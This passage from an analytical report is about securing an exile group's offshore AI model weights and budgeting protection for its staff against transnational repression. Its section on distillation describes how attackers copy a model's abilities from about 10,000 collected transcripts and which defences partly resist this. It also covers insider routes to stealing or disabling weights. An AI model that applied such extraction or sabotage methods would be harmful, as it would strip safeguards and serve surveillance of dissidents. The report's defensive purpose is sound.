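In 2013 Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, to manage its relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Through the job he became involved with Bader Binasaker, a close aide to the future Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, according to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. Prosecutors also accused Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, of looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. That December, after Twitter confronted him, Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia, out of reach of American courts.

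A US court convicted Abouammo in 2022 of giving the Saudi royal family personal information about dissidents and sentenced him to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025).

In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Abouammo's conviction for obstructing the investigation (Raymond, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026). He had falsified an invoice at his home in Seattle, so prosecutors should have charged him there and not in California, where the investigators worked (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). The court sent the case back to the appeals court, but did not clear him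 of passing on the data.

An employee who manages relations with celebrities and officials does not need private information about dissidents. A group that holds model weights should likewise remove any access that an employee's job does not require. It should also have someone review the access records while staff are still employed and within reach of the host country's courts.

### The Zoom employee

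Xinjiang Jin, a software engineer in China, was Zoom's main contact with Chinese law enforcement and intelligence, according to Reuters' *Zoom exec charged with disrupting Tiananmen meetings*. In May and June 2020, people outside China held Zoom meetings to commemorate the 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square. American prosecutors say Jin helped shut down some of these meetings at the Chinese government's request (US Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*).

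According to Gizmodo, prosecutors say Jin's accomplices joined the meetings from fake accounts with profile pictures related to terrorism or child pornography. Jin then allegedly cited those pictures as grounds under Zoom's rules for suspending the hosts.

Prosecutors charged Jin in December 2020 with conspiring to harass people across state lines and to transfer identifying information unlawfully. Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020) reports that Zoom confirmed it was the unnamed company in the charges. Zoom also fired him. Prosecutors later added Chinese officials to the case. The US Department of Justice believed all the defendants were in China and described them as at large, so no court has tested the accusations against Jin.

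Jin could silence the hosts by having their accounts suspended, without stealing anything from them. An employee with similar powers could disable a reserve when it was needed. Groups often require two people to approve copying the weights, as Anthropic does, but they should apply the same rule to deleting or changing the weights and to switching the model off. The two people should work in different countries, both outside the origin state. These rules slow urgent repairs, so the group needs a list of backup approvers who are available at night.

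A two-person rule cannot protect what staff remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods behind AI systems, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods. A state that abducts an engineer, as the Mossad abducted Krug, may learn how to build a similar model without accessing the weights.

### Whether a state would bother to steal the weights

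A state that wants a model's abilities often has easier ways to get them than stealing its weights. One is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The attacker needs only an account, or many accounts under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that foreign laboratories can copy abilities from American models without the original safeguards and pass them to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies.

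According to the blogger's account of Anthropic's August report, the company counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in a risky area such as hacking. At an assumed $1 each, 10,000 transcripts would cost $10,000, about the least that i-Soon charged to break into one inbox. Training the new model would cost more, and that model would gain only some of the original's abilities.

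Anthropic now hides much of what makes its transcripts useful for training. It summarises the model's reasoning, and for its newer Fable 5 model, a smaller model also paraphrases what Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. When Anthropic trained models on the resulting transcripts, they improved less at coding and hacking than before, while the results in biology were mixed. The company described these defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone determined to get round them. It also expects that closing off distillation will make stealing weights more attractive.

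A reserve has an advantage here because it doesn't have to sell access to strangers. If it knows every user, a state would first need to recruit one of them, and an unusually large number of questions from one account would stand out.

The origin state may also have a better model already. China has strong AI companies, and a state without them can download models with published weights. The blogger considers one of these, the Chinese model GLM 5.3, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Theft makes most sense if the reserve holds a model clearly better than any published one, or if the rulers want to learn what their opponents could do with the reserve. Otherwise the rulers have more reason to destroy the reserve than to copy it.

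This suggests a simpler kind of reserve, built on a published model. Nobody needs to steal such a model, and no state can destroy every copy, so a group that can do its work with one should choose it and have far less to guard. According to a passage quoted beneath Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI company used the published model GLM 5.2 on its own machines to investigate a break-in in July 2026, so none of the evidence had to leave the company. The reserve would still need chips and operators. The group should get its copy from the developer and record the fingerprint. If the developer answers to the origin state, the group should also test how the model handles questions about that state.

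### Attacks on data centres

A state can also attack the data centre where the weights are stored. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike also damaged one of its data centres in Bahrain. Amazon described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

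Cloud companies spread customers' data across several buildings in a region so that a fire in one does not stop the service. But a military attack can hit several of those buildings on the same day. A reserve should therefore keep its spare copy in a second country that is unlikely to be drawn into the same war.

A state that wants to destroy an exile group's computers is far more likely to use arson or cut a power line than to fire missiles at the host country, because sabotage is cheaper and easier to deny. The state could also act lawfully, for example by persuading the hosting company to cancel the group's contract. If the specialists brought the weights out of a company in the origin state, that company could accuse them of theft and ask a local court to seize the machines. The group should have a lawyer document who owns the weights before anyone challenges it.

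To run a saved copy, the group also needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. If each chip holds 140 gigabytes, the two-terabyte model needs at least 15 chips and the compressed version at least four, not counting the extra memory used while the model runs. The compressed version would fit on a single eight-chip server, so it makes a good emergency copy even if its answers are somewhat worse.

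### What exiles can do themselves

| Defence | Can a small group do it alone? | Help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted copies and a split key | Yes | Trusted people in several countries |
| Fingerprints and test questions | Yes | None |
| Two-person approval | Yes | Enough staff to cover nights and illness |
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes, on its own machines | The hosting company's consent, if it rents |
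| A guarded building | Partly | A commercial data centre |
| Finding planted or coerced staff | Partly | Government records and counter-intelligence |
| Chips that resist physical attack | No | Chip makers |
| Stopping an armed raid or a drone | No | The host's police and armed forces |

Most of the defences a group can run alone protect against loss and tampering, the threats it has most reason to fear. These defences cost little apart from storage and staff time. Protection against theft by a capable state depends much more on others. Thiergart and colleagues point out that only governments and their contractors can get some of the best equipment, such as the encryption devices that American agencies certify for their own use.

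A host state that helps the group gains influence over the reserve. It may ask for a copy of the weights, a say in who works there or the power to order a shutdown. A later government friendlier to the origin state would inherit whatever the first one obtained. The group should get the terms in writing and keep the host's officials from holding enough key shares to open the spare copies. Some hosts will refuse these conditions, and the group must then choose between police protection and independence.

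The group should rehearse recovering the weights at least twice a year, whatever help it gets. Three key holders meet, decrypt a spare copy on a machine that has never been online, check its fingerprint and run the test questions. The rehearsal exposes forgotten passwords, failed drives and software that no longer works with the available chips. It also puts the key holders in one place, so the group should choose a safe country, vary the date and tell nobody else where they are meeting.

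## What protection costs and how AI changes the sum

A group has to budget for its precautions a year or more ahead. A simple calculation can help it see which costs will grow as AI makes exiles cheaper to investigate, and which will stay about the same. Most of the inputs are guesses, so comparisons between the costs are more useful than the totals.

### The calculation

Suppose a state has a list of L exiles and spends B a year investigating them. If investigating one person costs a, the state can investigate B ÷ a people a year. Some of them will have something the state wants or a weakness it can use, and it then targets those people more closely, for example with spyware, a lure or a visit to their parents.

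A group on that list employs T technologists. The state already pursues k of them because they are well known, and it singles out a share s of the others it investigates. If it takes names from the list in no particular order, the average number of members who need high protection is:

H = k + s × (T − k) × B ÷ (a × L)

The last part, B ÷ (a × L), is the share of the list that the state can afford to investigate, and it can never be more than 1. The group's yearly bill is:

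C = b × T + h × H + r × R + W

Here b is the cost of basic protection for each technologist, h is the extra cost for each one who needs high protection, r is the cost for each of R relatives, and W is the cost of the site that holds the weights. AI affects the total by changing a. As a falls, H rises until the state has looked at everyone on its list.

The hypothetical group has 60 technologists, 200 relatives and one site. The attacker's prices are in dollars and the defender's in euros, and the calculation never adds the two together.

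| Symbol | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| B | $100,000 a year | Assumption |
| a | $400 with human analysts | Assumption: eight hours at $50 |
| L | 5,000 people | Assumption |
| k | 4 members | Assumption |
| s | 25% | Assumption |
| b | €1,500 | Assumption: €250 for a phone and security keys, €1,250 towards one shared technician |
| h | €40,000 | Assumption: €18,000 for a spare flat, €12,000 for 300 hours of guards, €10,000 for a lawyer, phone checks and a stronger door |
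| r | €500 | Assumption: a shared fund for lawyers and emergencies |
| W | €600,000 | Assumption: €350,000 for one guard at all hours, €175,000 to rent eight chips, €75,000 for the room, connection and spare copies |

The best evidence on how far the cost of researching a person can fall comes from Lermen and colleagues, whose AI agent did it in minutes for $1 to $4. A hundredfold cut, from $400 to $4, matches the top of that range. Their agent only had to put a name to an account, so a full file on someone's family, money and routines would probably cost more. A tenfold cut, to $40, leaves enough to pay someone to check each file for about 45 minutes.

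| | Human analysts | a cut by ten | a cut by a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person investigated | $400 | $40 | $4 |
| Share of the list investigated | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Members who need high protection | 4.7 | 11 | 18 |
| Basic protection | €90,000 | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| High protection | €188,000 | €440,000 | €720,000 |
| Relatives | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Site | €600,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 |
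| Total | €978,000 | €1,230,000 | €1,510,000 |

The group's bill rises by 26 per cent when *a* falls to a tenth, and by 54 per cent when it falls to a hundredth. The state spends $100,000 in every column. All of the increase comes from high protection, whose share of the bill grows from about a fifth to almost half.

The increase stops once *a* falls to $20, because the state can then afford to look at everybody on this list with this budget. Further savings do not put more members in danger, although the state could use them to add relatives, friends and local colleagues to the list.

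The same $100,000 also affects every other group on the list. If all 5,000 exiles belonged to groups like this one, their extra protection would cost about €44 million a year. Nobody would pay that, so most of the people newly exposed by cheap profiling would not get high protection.

### Costs that AI hardly changes

A guard, including one at the site, costs €40 an hour however many files the state can open, and the building needs the same locks, power and chips. Sending officers after someone also remains expensive. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, by Bankston and Soltani, estimated that covertly following one suspect costs American police $250 an hour on foot and $275 by car, according to The Dish's *Digital Stakeouts Are Dirt Cheap* (2014). At that rate, following one exile on foot day and night for four weeks would cost $168,000, more than the state's whole investigation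 budget in this example. Hired amateurs are much cheaper, as the murder of Samcam in Costa Rica showed, but the state still has to pay them for every day they spend outside a house.

Basic protection hardly changes, for a different reason. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), five language models wrote phishing emails based on a person's social media posts for between $0.002 and $0.004 each. At that cost, the state could write to all 60 technologists and 200 relatives for about a dollar. Automated phishing can also be effective. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which 54 per cent of people clicked on a link from a fully automated system, about the same as for human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing emails.

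Security keys block fake login pages equally well however many phishing emails arrive, so the group doesn't have to buy more keys as the emails increase. But the group can no longer save money by giving keys only to its best-known members. The technician will probably have more work too, because someone has to check the messages that members report. Hiring a second technician would add €75,000, or about 5 per cent of the bill in the last column.

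### Changing the assumptions

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them the result depends on.

| Changed assumption | Human analysts | a cut by ten | a cut by a hundred | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €978,000 | €1,230,000 | €1,510,000 | 54% |
| The group holds no weights | €378,000 | €630,000 | €910,000 | 141% |
| The state singles out 5% of those it investigates | €956,000 | €1,006,000 | €1,062,000 | 11% |
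| The state spends ten times as much | €1,230,000 | €1,510,000 | €1,510,000 | 23% |
| The state investigates this group first | €1,510,000 | €1,510,000 | €1,510,000 | 0% |
| Each singled-out member also gets a guard at all hours | €2,623,000 | €5,080,000 | €7,810,000 | 198% |
| The group moves singled-out members' relatives, at €10,000 each | €1,135,000 | €1,597,000 | €2,110,000 | 86% |

Cheaper profiling adds nothing to the protection bill of the group that the state investigates first. A state that knows about an offshore reserve would almost certainly start with the reserve's staff, and with human analysts it could already investigate 250 people, more than four times the group's size. The group should therefore have been paying to protect 18 people all along. AI makes more difference to exiles whom the state had no particular reason to look at. It also makes more difference when the state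 is poor, since a rich one could already afford to investigate half the list.

The cost depends heavily on s, the share singled out, and no public source gives a figure for it. A group can influence s by running the same kind of AI search on its own 60 members and removing what it finds. The search would cost about $240 at the top of the measured range. If the removals halved s, the bill in the last column would fall by €280,000. Staff time would cost far more than the search, and members would have to agree to be searched, but this would still be one of the best bargains available.

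Guards make the largest difference to the total, but even a round-the-clock guard costs little compared with the protection some governments buy. *The U.S. pays $2 million a month to protect Pompeo* (Lee, 2022) reports that the State Department was spending more than $2 million a month to protect Mike Pompeo, a former secretary of state, and Brian Hook, a former envoy for Iran, from Iranian threats. One year of that protection for one person would cost several times the group's budget. It can also last for years. Newsday reports that the department had extended Hook's protection 16 times since he left office in January 2021. An exile group will never be able to buy such protection, so it should plan to avoid needing it by hiding addresses and moving people.

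Sharing flats can bring h down. Eighteen people are unlikely to all need emergency flats on the same night, so four flats might be enough, which would save €252,000 a year. But anyone who has stayed in a flat could reveal its address under pressure, so the group would have to give up any flat whose former guest had reported being approached.

W pays for protection against loss, accidents and ordinary thieves, not against a leading intelligence service.

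### People who withdraw

When an exile gives up speaking out, the state that wanted their silence has succeeded, but financial records don't show this loss. The best evidence of how exiles are silenced comes from two interview studies by Citizen Lab.

Citizen Lab's *Psychological and Emotional War* (2022) is based on interviews in 2020 and 2021 with 18 people who had moved or fled to Canada from places including Syria, Saudi Arabia, Tibet, Hong Kong and Iran. They described anxiety and burnout, and said they weighed every word they posted. Many avoided other people from their own country, in case one of them was an informant.

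One of them, a Hong Kong activist whom the study calls Li, received threats that gave the number of the hotel room she was about to stay in. She stopped letting friends mention her online and would not post a photo of her lunch, since it might show where she was. The police told her they could do nothing. She kept working, as did several others. One Syrian had given up political activism in Canada but said the attacks had made them "fiercer".

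Citizen Lab's *No Escape* (2024) is a much larger study, based on interviews with 85 women between August 2022 and March 2024. The women came from 24 countries and lived in 23 host countries, and most were human rights defenders or journalists. Some had withdrawn from their work, at least for a time. An Azerbaijani woman gave up human rights work after two decades to protect her health and her family. An Eritrean activist took breaks to recover and knew other women who had quit for good.

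Many more kept working but got less done. Some spent hours reading through insults to block and report the accounts behind them. Others stopped speaking in public and turned to research or organising behind the scenes. A Syrian in Britain switched to projects about other countries. An Azerbaijani journalist in Norway went into debt to pay her arrested brothers' legal costs and support the family.

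These studies cannot show how many exiles give up. Citizen Lab (2024) acknowledges that it looked mainly for active defenders and journalists, so it may have missed people whom the attacks had silenced. Some participants may also have played down their distress to seem strong, or exaggerated the danger. Neither study checked the attacks technically or confirmed who was behind them. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute reports the same pattern from over 80 interviews, but it is not independent confirmation because two Citizen Lab staff wrote it using the lab's own research.

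Including withdrawal in the calculation requires another guess. Suppose a quarter of the members who need high protection leave, and recruiting and training each replacement costs €60,000. With human analysts, the group would lose about one person and €70,000. After a hundredfold cut in a, it would lose four or five people and €270,000. That would add about €200,000 to the €532,000 rise in the cost of high protection. Even with the money to recruit, the group could not quickly replace someone whom a frightened community trusts.

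Fear can spread to people the state has never investigated. An Iranian journalist in the 2024 study thought the authorities exaggerated how much they could see to intimidate exiles. A group could have the same effect on its members by telling them that AI can find anybody, and some will then leave because of a danger that may never reach them. It is better to tell them what a search of their own posts found, what the group has removed and what remains.

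Protection can also drive people out. Moving house, avoiding exile gatherings and asking permission to travel all isolate people, and isolation is one of the harms the participants described. The group should therefore ask members which restrictions they can live with for several years, and drop some of the others even if that leaves a little more risk.

Citizen Lab recommends counselling and peer support groups for exiles. At an assumed €100 a session, ten counselling sessions a year for each of 18 people would cost €18,000, less than half the price of high protection for one person. Participants in the study also valued having someone they trusted to ask about digital security, often a friend or fellow activist. The shared technician can fill this role if members do not feel foolish for asking. Some women in the study had kept quiet about gaps in their knowledge to avoid confirming a stereotype.

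### Whether AI favours the pursuer

Deibert expects a "tsunami" of new cases in Canada. He is certain that AI will let states monitor and target exiles faster, more precisely and in greater numbers. He notes that surveillance companies already advertise AI features, and that cheap deanonymisation could endanger people for things they wrote under a pseudonym years ago. Precautions taken now cannot fully remove that risk.

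AI is only one of his three reasons. The others are the United States' turn against migrants and dissidents, and Canada's foreign policy of seeking closer relations with China and India. A wave of cases in Canada would therefore fit his forecast without showing that AI had caused it.

The opposing case is that finding exiles was never the main difficulty. Its arguments are familiar, though nobody seems to have set them out in full. A state also needs access to the person, someone willing to do the work, and confidence that it can withstand the diplomatic consequences. On this view, AI does little to provide any of these, and defenders can also use it to test their exposure, sort login records and find flaws in software.

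The record of physical attacks supports this argument. Host governments helped in most of the recorded incidents, and an official must still sign a deportation order even if AI wrote the file behind it. Zam's pursuers had to get him to Iraq, and Khashoggi's killers waited for him at a consulate he had already visited.

The opposing case is weaker on threats and harassment, which are far more common and don't require anyone to cross a border. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that digital methods cost less than sending agents abroad, are less "politically explosive" and are harder to trace to a government. If diplomatic risk holds a state back, it has a good reason to do more online, where AI helps most.

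AI may also make willing agents easier to recruit, since the operator in Syria could approach possible informants without speaking Arabic. But AI reduced the need for linguists and analysts more than the need for spies. The operation still depended on people agreeing to take the money, and Anthropic suspects that the operator was preparing the results for a human case officer.

Language used to give some communities a little protection, because few foreign attackers could write to them convincingly. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) cites research that links better AI-generated language to a sharp increase in attacks on Japanese users. Speakers of Uyghur or Tibetan may well lose the same protection as models improve in those languages. The paper also proposes AI agents to help defenders counter targeted emails to senior staff. A small group could use such a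 tool but would have to let it read the group's email.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that the available data on complaints and security breaches cannot show whether phishing attacks are becoming more or less targeted. People still fall for crude messages as well as polished ones, so some attackers may see little reason to tailor their messages. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites OpenAI's observation that attackers often add AI to existing methods without gaining a fundamentally new ability. The paper still treats the added scale and credibility as an immediate danger, because attackers no longer need a special reason to choose a small organisation.

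American intelligence reports are no more decisive. According to the Congressional Research Service, intelligence agencies judged in their 2024 threat assessment that governments were likely to use generative AI for transnational repression. The 2025 and 2026 assessments don't mention the subject, but that doesn't mean the forecast was wrong, because a new administration with different priorities took office in January 2025.

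| Observation | Side it supports | Why it is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese office now does the work of many teams of analysts | Deibert | Nobody has linked its files to a physical attack |
| A hired man searched for Masih Alinejad for months without finding her | Deibert | It is one case, and she was already hiding |
| Host governments helped in most recorded incidents | Opposing case | The count leaves out hacking and threats |
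| Recorded physical incidents fell from 160 in 2024 to 126 in 2025 | Opposing case, weakly | Mass events distort both years, and the later figure will probably rise |

To represent the opposing case, the calculation can limit how many people the state can act against. Suppose the state has enough agents, and is willing to take enough risk, to pursue only two more of the group's members each year, however many files it opens. If the group knew which two, it would need high protection for six people, at a cost of €1,030,000, only 5 per cent more than with human analysts.

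But the group will not usually know which two. In the last column of the first example, the state would find 14 lesser-known members worth pursuing and might choose any of them. Protecting all 14 costs €480,000 more than protecting the right two. A good warning from the police, an AI company or a member who reports a strange call could therefore save the group a lot of money.

The limit also does not stop the state from choosing better targets. With human analysts, there is a 5 per cent chance that it has looked at the group's most vulnerable obscure member, who might be the systems administrator. Once it can check everyone, it will find that person. Each attack could then do more damage even if the number of attacks stayed the same, and yearly totals would not show the difference.

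Better evidence would come from exiles whom states used to ignore. Exile groups could record each year how many members with no public profile received an approach that used accurate personal details, and how many of their relatives were visited by officials. A steep rise across several groups would support Deibert, especially if it included exiles from poor states. If the approaches kept going to the same well-known people, the opposing case would look stronger. Groups would have to count the same way every year, because recently trained members will notice and report more. They should also share only totals, since a state could use a list of who has been approached to work out which of its attempts had gone unnoticed.
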